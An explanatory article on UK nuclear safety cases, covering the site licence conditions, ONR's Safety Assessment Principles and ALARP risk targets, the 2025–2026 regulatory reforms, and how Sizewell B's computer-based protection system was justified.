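# Safety cases in UK nuclear regulation and the ONR Safety Assessment Principles

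## What the site licence requires: the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a nuclear installation is safe at a given stage of its life. The term also covers the documents that make up the argument. In Britain, operating a nuclear reactor or certain other nuclear plants requires a site licence. The licence obliges its holder, the licensee, to produce a safety case and to run the plant within the limits the case identifies. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants the licences and assesses the safety cases. Its inspectors use guidance called the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), which is not legally binding and is not a design standard.

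The licensee always has prime responsibility for safety. ONR can withhold permission or order a shutdown, but it does not write the safety case or choose the design.

### From the Windscale fire to ONR

In October 1957 the core of a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons caught fire at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast. The fire released radioactive iodine, and the authorities poured away the milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959 introduced site licences but exempted the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale.

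The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 replaced the 1959 Act and is still the basis of licensing. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a barristers' summary of the law, sets out its main provisions. Section 1 prohibits anyone from operating a reactor without a licence. Only a corporate body can hold a licence, and the holder cannot transfer it. ONR must attach whatever conditions it "considers necessary or desirable in the interests of safety", and it attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence.

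The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 sets a more general duty, requiring nearly every employer in the country to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The nuclear inspectors worked for many years inside the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator. The Energy Act 2013 made ONR a separate statutory body from April 2014.

People in the industry usually express the 1974 duty as reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. To decide whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable, an employer weighs the risk it would remove against the money, time and trouble it would take. Since a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the courts have let an employer refuse a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer may therefore have to install a guard rail that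 costs somewhat more than the harm it would probably prevent, but not one that costs a thousand times more. Parliament has never defined how large a disproportion counts as gross, and much of the argument about British nuclear regulation is about where to draw that line.

Both the 1974 Act and most of the licence conditions are goal-setting regulation: they set the outcome and leave the operator to choose the means and justify them. Many conditions require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for something, without specifying what those arrangements should be. The United States relies much more on specific technical rules. Where there is no detailed rule to comply with, the British licensee has to show in the safety case that its chosen means are good enough.

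### The licence conditions in order of use

The central duty is in Licence Condition 23 (LC23), which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces. The licensee must produce "an adequate safety case" for any operation that may affect safety. The case must demonstrate that the operation is safe and identify the limits and conditions that keep it so. These are the plant's operating rules, and the licensee must stay within them at all times. "Operation" includes maintenance, testing and the storage of radioactive waste. ONR's *Licence Condition 23*, a guide for inspectors, says that one check per shift may be enough to satisfy "at all times" for some rules.

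LC14 governs how the licensee produces a safety case and who checks it. ONR's *LC 14* (January 2026), the guide to this condition, tells inspectors to look for a system that grades each safety document by the harm that could follow if the work behind it were wrong, rather than by the calculated risk. Otherwise, a case that mistakenly calculated a very low risk would receive only a light review. For the higher grades, people who neither wrote the case nor run the plant should assess it, and it then goes to the licensee's nuclear safety committee. Under LC13, that committee has at least seven members, including at least one from outside the licensee's operation, and the licensee must notify ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice.

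LC15 requires periodic review of the case.

LC19 to LC22 apply when the plant itself is changing. LC19 covers the construction of new plant, LC20 changes to a design during construction, LC21 commissioning, and LC22 modifications to existing plant and experiments on it. Under each condition, the licensee must justify the safety of the work in writing and, where appropriate, divide the work into stages. LC21 is the strictest, since nobody may operate a new plant, except to commission it, until the licensee has considered the test results and a safety case that accounts for every relevant modification since construction began. The licence defines "modification" to include an alteration to a safety case, so LC22's change control applies even when the licensee changes only the safety case and not the plant.

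### Where ONR's permission comes in

The licence conditions let ONR choose when to intervene, usually with the words "where ONR so specifies", so it does not approve every safety case. If ONR specifies a stage of construction, commissioning or modification, the licensee may not begin that stage without ONR's consent. ONR can also require its consent before nuclear material first arrives at a new installation, before operation starts, and before a reactor restarts after a maintenance shutdown. It can approve particular operating rules, which the licensee then cannot change without further approval. It can also direct a licensee to halt construction or shut down a plant. The licensee authorises all other activities itself, under arrangements that ONR inspects by sampling.

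Generic Design Assessment (GDA) is a voluntary process in which ONR and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design without reference to any particular site. It lets a company that sells reactors find out whether the British regulators are likely to accept its design long before anyone has a site or a licence. GDA has three steps: initiation, fundamental assessment and detailed assessment. If a design passes all three, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation and the Environment Agency issues a parallel statement. Neither is a licence, and the future operator still has to make a safety case for its own site.

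GDA has been slow. According to ONR's technical guidance, the first round opened in 2007 with four designs, two of which the vendors withdrew. Of the other two, the UK EPR finished in 2012 and Westinghouse's AP1000 in 2017, after a pause of several years. A Hitachi-GE boiling water reactor took from 2013 to 2017, and the Chinese-designed UK HPR1000 from 2017 to 2022. The regulators now aim for two years, but ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* leaves the initiation step out of that target because its length depends partly on the vendor's readiness. According to the Environment Agency's *GE Vernova Hitachi’s BWRX-300 completes Generic Design Assessment*, initiation took a year for that small reactor, which went through only the first two steps. A vendor should therefore expect the whole process to take more than two years. ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new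 frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026) announces a policy on using the judgements of regulators abroad, which may save more work.

### What a case contains

ONR's *Safety cases*, the main guide for inspectors on the subject, asks for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion about safety, for example that the fuel will contain its radioactive material during any fault the designers expect. The argument is the reasoning that shows the claim follows from the evidence. The evidence consists of calculations, test results, operating experience and data on how reliably people perform a task. ONR does not require these three terms or any particular layout. A safety case usually has a summary report at the top that can be read by itself, more detailed reports below it, and test and maintenance records at the bottom.

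Most of the technical effort goes into fault analysis. The licensee lists what could go wrong, from a stuck valve to an earthquake, and estimates how likely each event is and how much harm it could do. It then works out which safety functions must be maintained. In a reactor, these are controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and confining radioactivity. For the most significant faults, the licensee carries out design basis analysis, which uses cautious assumptions to test whether the plant's protection can cope. Many operating rules come directly from this analysis.

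At the early design stage, a safety case consists largely of intentions and principles. By the time the plant operates, it should contain fully developed arguments and evidence. The licensee owns the case at every stage, even if a contractor wrote it. The people who will use the case should help prepare it.

### An illustrative example: loss of coolant flow

The reactor and all figures in this example are imaginary. Electric pumps push water through the core to carry away heat. In the fault, the pumps lose electricity while the reactor is at full power. The pumps slow down, the flow drops, and the fuel overheats within seconds unless control rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

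**Claim.** The metal cladding around the fuel stays intact, so the radioactive material stays inside it.

**Argument.** The protection system detects the falling flow and releases the rods in time. Calculation shows that the cladding survives if the rods are fully in before the flow drops to 75% of normal. The flow falls by 5 percentage points a second. Processing the signal and dropping the rods takes 2 seconds, in which the flow loses 10 points, so the shutdown has to begin while the true flow is still at least 85%. The flow meters can read up to 2 points too high, so the system must act as soon as a meter shows 87%.

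**Evidence.** Engineers have switched off the pumps in a test and recorded how the flow decays. They have timed the rods, calibrated the meters, and compared the computer model of the core with experiments.

**Operating limit.** The shutdown setting must be no lower than 87% of normal flow. A second rule requires at least three of the four flow-measuring channels to be working whenever the reactor is at power. Operators can check both rules directly, as ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* recommends. Under that guidance, a rule should use quantities that operators can measure, such as pressure or temperature, in preference to heat flux at the cladding surface, and should leave room for instrument error.

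Technicians time the rods at every refuelling. If the total delay had grown from 2 seconds to 3, the same arithmetic would put the lowest safe setting at 92%, and the old setting would no longer protect the fuel. They also test each flow channel, because a channel can fail unnoticed until it is needed. The chance that it fails when needed, called its probability of failure on demand, is roughly λT/2, where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. For a channel that averages one hidden failure in 50 years, this is about 1 in 1,200 with monthly tests and 1 in 100 with yearly tests. If the safety case relies on the 1 in 1,200 figure, the monthly test is compulsory. It goes into the maintenance schedule, and LC28 requires the licensee to carry it out on time.

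To show that the risk was ALARP, a licensee that complied with these rules would still have to consider whether any further measure was reasonably practicable, such as a second shutdown signal based on pump speed instead of flow.

### Paperwork for the regulator

The chain from fault to maintenance test is useful only if the people at the plant know about it. Critics have complained for years that many safety cases exist mainly to satisfy outsiders.

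The best-known example is the RAF Nimrod XV230, which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave QC, who led the independent review, strongly criticised the aircraft type's safety case in his 2009 report, and ONR reprints his list of failings as an appendix for its inspectors. Staff at the aircraft's home base did not know that the original case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer. More generally, Haddon-Cave found that poor cases were far too long, gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as designed, with no allowance for their age. Owners handed the writing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The most fundamental fault was that the writers set out to show that the aircraft was safe when they should have been asking what could make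 it unsafe.

The appendix also reproduces seven "traps" described by Tim Kelly of the University of York. The worst, in his view, is treating the document as the goal. Another is taking comfort from elaborate diagrams of claims, arguments and evidence, since the number of boxes is no guide to the quality of the reasoning. ONR expects licensees to build the Nimrod lessons into their LC14 arrangements.

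The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce provided more direct evidence about the condition of nuclear safety cases than a military aircraft can. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced it in February 2025. The economist John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led it with four colleagues from the nuclear industry, nuclear regulation and law. Their November 2025 report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), made 47 recommendations. It described safety cases that had grown so long and technical that the people who needed them could no longer see the main hazards. It attributed much of this to incentives. Licensees overcomplicate cases because they fear a challenge from the regulator and the resulting delay, and weak competition gives them little reason to economise. Licensees and the regulator then both send work out to consultants, who profit from complexity.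 Recommendation 5 called for a "reset" by March 2026, with shorter cases written once again for the licensee's own use.

In one example from the report, a licensee told the Taskforce that it had decided against modular manufacturing methods, which could have saved considerable time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like them. The regulator told the Taskforce that nobody had asked it about them.

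This evidence is suggestive rather than firm. Fingleton did not cite individual responses, so that people would speak openly, but this means outsiders cannot check them. Some of the sharpest criticism concerns the defence sector, where a separate regulator relies heavily on contractors. Still, ONR did not dispute the diagnosis. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* adopted the Taskforce's aim of returning cases to their "original purpose".

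### The 2026 guidance and its effect so far

ONR responded with the guide *Safety cases* (TAG-001), published in June 2026. A Technical Assessment Guide (TAG) advises inspectors on one topic in support of the SAPs. TAG-001 replaced TAG-051, on the purpose and content of safety cases, and TAG-050, on periodic review. It names nine qualities of an adequate case and lists symptoms of trouble for each, several of which closely match Haddon-Cave's list.

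| Quality | What ONR expects | A typical symptom of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The case matches the plant, its people and its processes | It misses ageing or past modifications |
| Usable | Its users can find it, follow it and trace its references | The summary document drowns in detail |
| Complete | It covers every operating mode, fault and hazard | Authors bolt on the ALARP argument after the decisions |
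| Evidential | Evidence that others can verify supports the claims | Expert judgement goes unchallenged |
| Robust | It applies sound principles, such as layers of defence, in proportion to the risk | Probability figures make up for weak engineering |
| Integrated | It deals with neighbouring plants and shared services | The parts are there but no route map connects them |
| Balanced | It is open about weaknesses and uncertainty | A "good news culture" explains difficulties away |
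| Forward-thinking | It looks ahead to ageing, waste and decommissioning | Planning for decommissioning is inadequate |
| Implementable | It brings out the limits, tests and training that staff need | Requirements lie scattered through the text |

The guide also contains ONR's first expectations on artificial intelligence in safety cases. A case should be open about where and how AI was used, whether to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis. The licensee should apply enough oversight to be confident that the material is fit for purpose. ONR does not ban any use of AI or specify any technical test, and it describes these expectations as initial, pending revision of the SAPs.

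The guide should save work where a job on a licensed site resembles radiation work in a hospital or factory and has no significant effect on nuclear safety, because the ordinary radiation risk assessment will usually serve as the safety case. Otherwise the changes are mostly editorial. According to ONR's revision note, the guide cuts repetition "without any fundamental changes in the standards expected", except on AI. Licensees must therefore prove as much as before, but may be able to do so in fewer pages. The guide can stop inspectors from asking for needless detail, but it has much less influence on licensees who volunteer it because they fear delay. The Taskforce considers that fear a large part of the problem.

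No evidence has yet appeared that safety cases have become simpler. In March 2026 the government committed to all 47 recommendations, and senior executives of the site operators promised ONR that they would simplify their safety case structures. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* reports the promise and sets mid-2027 as the date for new methods to be fully in use. In September ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, wrote to the Chancellor about the regulator's reforms. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) quotes ONR's summary, which lists the revised guidance among the steps already taken. Neither account gives the length, cost or assessment time of any case before and after the reset.

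The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers judged in August that nothing ONR had done so far amounted to a "radical reset" of licensing, though they thought it was still early. They also questioned how short a safety case can get, since it must still contain enough technical detail to satisfy ONR that the licensee has the risks under control. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. That count covers the whole programme, and the think tank blamed the delay mainly on government departments. A fair test for safety cases would compare one written under the new guide with the previous one for the same plant, counting both the pages and the operators who have read it.

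## How inspectors judge a case: the Safety Assessment Principles and their risk figures

The licence requires an "adequate" safety case, and ONR has to decide what counts as adequate. Its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (SAPs, 2014) is meant to make inspectors' decisions consistent. It contains more than 200 pages of numbered principles and explanation, on subjects from the choice of site to the graphite cores of older reactors. A few fundamental principles use the word "must" because they reflect the law. Most use "should", and a licensee may depart from these if it can show that its own approach is as safe.

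The nuclear inspectorate published the first principles in 1979 and another edition in 1992. The 2006 edition introduced the numbering that inspectors still use. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Chief Nuclear Inspector found no significant gaps in the principles but recommended a review, which led to the 2014 edition. A revision in January 2020 only corrected errors and updated references to legislation. In July 2026, ONR began consulting on a complete rewrite that is roughly half as long. nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), a repost of ONR's notice, gives December 2026 as the date for the final text. Inspectors work with the 2014 edition until the new one takes effect.

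### Choosing principles and sampling the case

The SAPs are a reference set, and inspectors apply only the principles that fit the plant and the decision. For example, they do not apply the principles on reactor cores to a fuel store, and they assess a modification against only those that bear on the change. The depth of the assessment depends on the hazard, the novelty of the design and the uncertainty of the analysis. ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), adds to these factors what ONR knows about the licensee's past performance.

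Inspectors then read a sample of the case. In the imaginary reactor whose coolant pumps lose power, an operating rule allows one of the four flow-measuring channels to be out of service. The principles on fault analysis require the licensee to assume that another channel fails, which leaves two. An inspector could check this one point by asking for evidence that two channels are enough to shut the reactor down. A clear answer gives some confidence in the parts of the case that the inspector has not read, while a poor one is a reason to read more.

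Inspectors base their final judgement on the overall balance of safety, so a plant can fall short on one principle and still have an adequate case. ONR also warns inspectors against haggling over numbers. A licensee doesn't make a plant safer by refining its data until an estimate falls just below a target, and inspectors should take a pessimistic view of any target that a plant only just meets.

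### Defence in depth and the three kinds of fault analysis

Much of what inspectors look for comes under defence in depth, the practice of putting several barriers between a fault and a release of radioactivity. ONR uses five levels, taken from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first is careful design and maintenance, which prevent faults. The second is controls and alarms, which detect and correct departures from normal operation. The third is safety systems, which stop a fault that develops anyway, as the falling control rods do in the pump example. The fourth is the equipment and procedures for a severe accident, and the fifth is the emergency response on and off the site. The levels should be as independent as possible, so that a single event is less likely to defeat several of them. The Fukushima tsunami, for example, flooded both emergency generators and electrical switchgear.

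Licensees test these barriers with three kinds of analysis.

**Design basis analysis**, the cautious check that the protection can cope, covers plant faults expected more often than about once in 100,000 years, and natural hazards as rare as the 1-in-10,000-year flood or earthquake. The analysts assume the worst state of maintenance that the operating rules allow, plus one more failure in the protection, and they do not count on help from ordinary equipment. They also look for a "cliff edge", where a slightly worse fault would have far worse consequences. The result is a pass or fail rather than a calculated risk.

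**Probabilistic safety analysis** (PSA) estimates how often accidents of each size will happen, including accidents that need several failures at once. It uses realistic assumptions instead of cautious ones. If the pumps lose power once in ten years and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed, the combination happens about once in a million years. A PSA for a power reactor adds up many such sequences. It is good at exposing an unbalanced design, and ONR expects no single class of accident to contribute more than about a tenth of the total. Its results depend on failure data that may be sparse, and they leave out any fault the analysts didn't think of.

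**Severe accident analysis** starts after the protection has failed, for example with a core that is already melting. The licensee uses it to find out what could still limit the release and to plan for it, and also to argue that the design has "practically eliminated" the worst accidents. To support that claim, the licensee must show that the accident is physically impossible, or give solid engineering reasons, not just a low calculated probability, for high confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

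### How much risk is tolerable

ONR judges the estimates from a PSA against a scale taken from the Health and Safety Executive's *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992). The Executive extended this scale to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable except in unusual circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for both. Anything in between is "tolerable", which means society will live with it for its benefits, provided the operator keeps it ALARP.

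These bands are separate from the legal duty to do everything reasonably practicable. A licensee may meet that duty and still run an unacceptable risk, or breach it by refusing a cheap improvement even though its risk is broadly acceptable.

The 2014 SAPs turn the bands into nine numerical targets, each with two levels. The Basic Safety Level (BSL) marks the start of the unacceptable region, and new plants should at least meet it. The Basic Safety Objective (BSO) marks the point below which inspectors need not seek further improvement. Three targets cover radiation doses in normal operation, one covers design basis faults and five cover accidents.

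Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects the harm radiation does to the body. The average person in Britain receives between 2 and 3 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources. ONR converts dose to risk by assuming a 5% chance of death per sievert, or 1,000 mSv. The BSO for people living near a site is 0.02 mSv a year, so

0.00002 Sv × 0.05 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million a year.

The BSL for the same people is 1 mSv a year, which gives a risk of 1 in 20,000. This BSL and the 20 mSv one for radiation workers are also legal dose limits. The other BSLs have no legal force. An old plant that exceeds one of them may keep operating for a time if the licensee has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk quickly, but ONR expects a plan to reduce it and considers whether to order a shutdown.

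For accidents, the target licensees use most covers people off the site. For each dose band, it applies to the total frequency of all accidents at one facility that would give a dose in that band to a hypothetical person who stays directly downwind.

| Dose off site (mSv) | BSL (total frequency a year) | BSO (total frequency a year) | What the dose would mean locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | Extra radiation surveys, possible advice on food |
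| 1–10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Food restrictions likely |
| 10–100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Sheltering or iodine tablets likely near a reactor, evacuation possible next to the site |
| 100–1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Evacuation of the nearby population likely |
| Over 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Early deaths from radiation become possible |

Suppose that a plant's PSA finds accidents giving 10 to 100 mSv off site, with a total frequency of 5 in 10,000 a year. That is a twentieth of the BSL of 1 in 100 and five times the BSO of 1 in 10,000. Because the frequency lies between the two levels, whether the plant is acceptable depends on whether the licensee can show that the risk is ALARP.

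Annual averages can also hide short periods of high risk. If a licensee disconnects a safety system for a week, the risk may be high that week but low when averaged over the year. ONR does not accept the averaging as a justification and expects the licensee to provide alternative protection while the system is out of action.

### The ALARP test, step by step

The test starts with relevant good practice, the established measures that normally make a risk ALARP in similar circumstances. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (TAG-005, October 2025) ranks the sources of good practice. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight in court, followed by regulators' published guidance, then national, international and industry standards, and last unwritten industry practice. "Good" means good enough to satisfy the law. Best practice may go further than the law requires, and inspectors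 should not normally ask for it. For a well-understood hazard, the licensee often has to show only that it follows relevant good practice.

Relevant good practice is a regulator's concept and does not appear in legislation. ONR reaffirmed this in a 2026 policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, which Wangmo mentions in covering the reforms. A licensee may therefore choose another method, but ONR will usually want evidence that it reduces the risk by as much.

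For a novel or high risk, good practice is only the starting point, and the licensee has to compare options. It should begin with the safest option and work down, preferring to remove a hazard rather than control it, and to rely on engineered protection rather than instructions to staff. It should also consider partial measures, such as installing a connection for a mobile pump at an old plant that has no room for a second cooling system.

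The licensee must then adopt the safest option unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. In most cases, licensees settle this with reasoned argument. Where a licensee uses cost-benefit analysis, the cost can include lost profit as well as equipment and training, but the company's ability to afford the measure is irrelevant. The benefit is the reduction in accident frequency multiplied by the monetary value of the harm, including clean-up. The licensee then applies a disproportion factor. At the public inquiry into Sizewell B in the 1980s, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested a factor of up to three for workers, and for the public about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is higher. TAG-005 still quotes these figures.

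The plant in the example could fit a filter that cuts the accident frequency from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose that each accident would do £200 million of harm, that the plant has 30 years left, and that the filter costs £10 million. Without discounting future years, the sum is:

- Benefit a year: 0.0004 × £200 million = £80,000
- Benefit over 30 years: £2.4 million
- Justified spending with a factor of 2: £4.8 million
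- Justified spending with a factor of 10: £24 million

The break-even factor is a little over four, so the licensee can refuse the filter at a factor of two but must fit it at ten. TAG-005 has no rule for choosing a factor between two and ten, which leaves the decision to judgement. Even with such a rule, the calculation could not decide the matter alone, because ONR does not accept cost-benefit analysis as the whole of an ALARP argument. ONR also does not accept it as a reason to reject good practice unless the alternative is at least as safe.

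### What the 2026 draft changes

ONR proposes to replace the BSO with a Regulatory Focus Level (RFL) and to call the targets "risk indicators". The new names address confusion over whether BSOs are design targets. The 2014 SAPs advise operators that BSOs are generally unsuitable for that purpose, while TAG-005 advises inspectors that new facilities should aim to meet them where reasonably practicable. Under the draft, licensees choose their own measures of risk, and inspectors use the RFL only to decide where to stop.

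The draft merges two closely related accident targets and raises four of the lower dose figures, but leaves the accident frequencies in the table above unchanged.

| Who receives the dose | 2014 BSO (mSv) | 2026 draft RFL (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Site staff who do not work with radiation, per year of normal operation | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Anyone off site, per year of normal operation | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Anyone on site, from a design basis fault | 0.1 | 0.5 |
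| Anyone off site, from a design basis fault | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A plant that gives its nearest neighbour 0.05 mSv a year exposes that person to a risk of about 1 in 400,000, on ONR's conversion. This dose is above the BSO in the 2014 edition, so an inspector may ask what more the licensee could do. Under the draft, it is below the RFL, and the inspector should check only that the estimate is credible and that the arguments have a sound basis.

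The draft defines the RFL as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, which it still puts at a risk of 1 in a million, but the new off-site figure of 0.1 mSv a year carries a risk of 5 in a million on the 2014 conversion. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) justifies the figure by the doses found around nuclear sites and the practical accuracy of measurement, and gives no risk calculation. The 2014 BSO for radiation workers, 1 mSv a year, also exceeded the broadly acceptable level, by a factor of about 40, and ONR defended it as consistent with ALARP.

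The legal duty has no lower cut-off. The 2014 SAPs state that inspectors may stop at the BSO but the licensee may not. ONR left this out of the draft's chapter on risk, although the chapter still describes ALARP as the fundamental legal requirement. The policy and the duty are compatible in principle, because a regulator can decide how to spend its time without changing the law. A licensee that stopped at the RFL would still have to justify that decision in court.

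The duty is weaker in practice if nobody checks compliance, but at these doses it requires little spending. Cutting the neighbour's dose from 0.05 to 0.02 mSv removes a risk of 1.5 in a million a year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million and the disproportion factor is two, the law would justify spending about £6 a year for each person exposed. That rules out new engineering but not cheap steps such as moving a drum of waste away from the fence, which an inspector's question could still prompt.

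### Does ALARP only ever tighten?

The Taskforce in effect criticises ALARP for working as a ratchet, in which each improvement becomes the good practice that the next plant has to match and nobody has a reason to go back. ONR's own documents give this criticism some support. The 2014 SAPs tell inspectors that licensees should always seek improvements, however high their standards already are. The inspectorate lowered several BSOs in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen by more than a factor of three, while estimates of the risk per unit of dose had hardly changed.

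The ratchet has limits. The 0.02 mSv figure for the public has not changed since 1992. TAG-005 also allows a company building a series of identical reactors to use the previous one as a template, generally without reopening settled ALARP arguments. A witness for the Taskforce told a UK Parliament committee in April 2026 that it had identified "a systems problem" and was not simply accusing regulators of being risk-averse.

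There is also a legal objection to gross disproportion, because the word "gross" came from the courts, not Parliament. Five years after the 1949 *Edwards* case, Lord Reid put the test more simply in the House of Lords. He said in *Marshall v Gotham* that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. A factor of ten makes a company spend £10 to prevent £1 of expected harm, and the same money might save more lives elsewhere. Defenders of the factor usually reply that risk estimates are uncertain, and that the people exposed neither chose the risk nor profit from it. ONR treats the *Edwards* test as settled law, so it cannot remove the test by rewriting its guidance.

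Inspectors also cannot weigh the wider case for building reactors. TAG-005 states ONR's understanding that it has no authority to consider decarbonisation or the need for a reliable electricity supply. This is a good argument for the Taskforce's main remedy, which NEI Magazine reports was for the government, rather than individual regulators, to set the national standard for tolerable risk. Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform* says the proposed Commission for Nuclear Regulation would also define acceptable levels of risk.

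Opponents doubt that ONR's regulation needed much correction. Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against the power station, argued in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that the regulation is already generally proportionate. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex go further in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), arguing that the reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence, play down safety risks and deny that any trade-off exists. On the trade-off, Fingleton did claim in the UK government's *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK* that simpler regulation could "maintain or enhance" safety. The draft SAPs give the critics only limited support so far. ONR has relaxed the point at which it stops asking about very small doses, but has not changed the accident frequencies or the legal dose limits.

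In its March 2026 response to Fingleton, the government promised an independent expert panel on the larger question of how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability of risk. A separate panel under Lord Vallance oversees the reforms as a whole, and ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) describes its first meeting. The risk panel does not appear to have reported, and according to Wangmo, the promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late by the end of September. ONR intends to update its risk framework once it has the risk panel's findings and is open to revising the SAPs again after the 2026 edition, so the new dose figures may soon change.

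## Justifying software: Sizewell B's primary protection system and later reactors

The pump example assumed a shutdown system that fails once in every 100,000 demands, a figure ONR would not accept if the system ran on software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors known as TAG-046, sets 1 in 10,000 as the lowest probability of failure on demand that a licensee can justify for a single computer-based system, and even that takes a great deal of evidence. The inspectors worked out much of their approach in the early 1990s for Sizewell B in Suffolk, the first British reactor with a computerised primary safety system.

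### Why software resists reliability figures

Engineers can estimate how often valves and relays wear out by counting the failures of many similar parts. Software fails because of design faults rather than wear. Somebody introduced these faults when writing the specification or the code, or when changing it later. Each fault stays hidden until the plant produces the inputs that trigger it, then causes a failure every time those inputs recur.

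In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report for the government's nuclear safety advisers, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) argued that probabilities still apply to software, because nobody knows which inputs the plant will produce next or which untested inputs would cause a failure. The probability is hard to estimate because a successful test of a program is weak evidence about similar cases. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that responds correctly when the coolant flow is 84% or 86% of normal may still fail at 85%.

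Spare channels don't protect against a fault in software that all the channels run. Suppose a protection system has four channels and needs any two to work, and the hardware of each fails independently once in 100 demands. The system fails only if at least three channels fail together, which happens about once in 250,000 demands. But if all four run the same program, and one demand in 1,000 triggers a fault in it, all four fail on that demand. The system then fails at least once in 1,000 demands, however many channels it has.

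### Two protection systems at Sizewell B

Sizewell B has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one that does not use computers. Betts and Welbourne (1992) explained in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* that each system has four redundant channels and acts when two of the four call for it. A single faulty channel therefore cannot shut the reactor down, and the system still works with two channels out of action.

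The primary system covers every fault in the design basis. The secondary covers only the "less unlikely faults", as a minister put it in Hansard (1989). Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, gives the arithmetic that makes two systems necessary. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, and regulators typically want releases to be rarer than about once in a million years. The protection must then fail less than once in 10 million demands. According to ONR, Sizewell B reached that figure by multiplication:

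1/1,000 (primary) × 1/10,000 (secondary) = 1/10,000,000

Rarer faults need less protection. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone reduces the frequency of an unprotected fault to once in 10 million years.

The plant's safety case needed only 1 in 1,000 from the primary system, and this figure for the software was less strict than the regulator's limit. In 1991 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), ONR's predecessor, judged that it could accept 1 in 10,000 for a software-based system that fully met a demanding special procedure, but thought nobody could practicably demonstrate 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and colleagues recommended a gap of this kind, with the evidence aimed at a better figure than the plant needs, to allow for uncertainty.

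Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently. Nuclear Electric, the company building the station, could argue for independence because the secondary system was simple hardware. The argument is much weaker for two programs, even if different teams write them, because both teams may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Other countries nevertheless accepted the argument for two programs. The French and Canadian figures below are Welbourne's understanding of the claims.

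| Reactor | Main system | Second system | Claims, main and second |
|---|---|---|---|
| French 1,300 MW series | Computers, about 40,000 lines of code | Different computers, for the more frequent faults | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Darlington, Canada | Computers | Different computers and languages | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Sizewell B | Computers, about 100,000 lines of code | No computers, for the more frequent faults | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

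If Darlington's systems are independent, they fail together once in 100 million demands. Littlewood and colleagues offered a rule of thumb, based on some experimental evidence, that a second program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. By that rule, Darlington's systems would fail together nearer once in 100,000 demands.

### Production excellence and independent confidence-building

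According to Hansard, an energy minister told Parliament in 1991 that the NII wanted excellence of production, an independent design assessment and comprehensive testing from Nuclear Electric. Principle ESS.27 of the 2014 SAPs sets out the same demands and groups the evidence into two "legs". TAG-046 explains how inspectors should judge each leg.

**Production excellence** concerns how the supplier made the system. The licensee has to show that the supplier followed current standards for nuclear software, justified any departure from them and worked under a modern quality management system. The supplier must also have every function tested by people who did not specify or design the system, and further tests must show that the system works with the real plant. For a reactor's main protection system, ONR suggests about 12 months of on-site testing before active commissioning.

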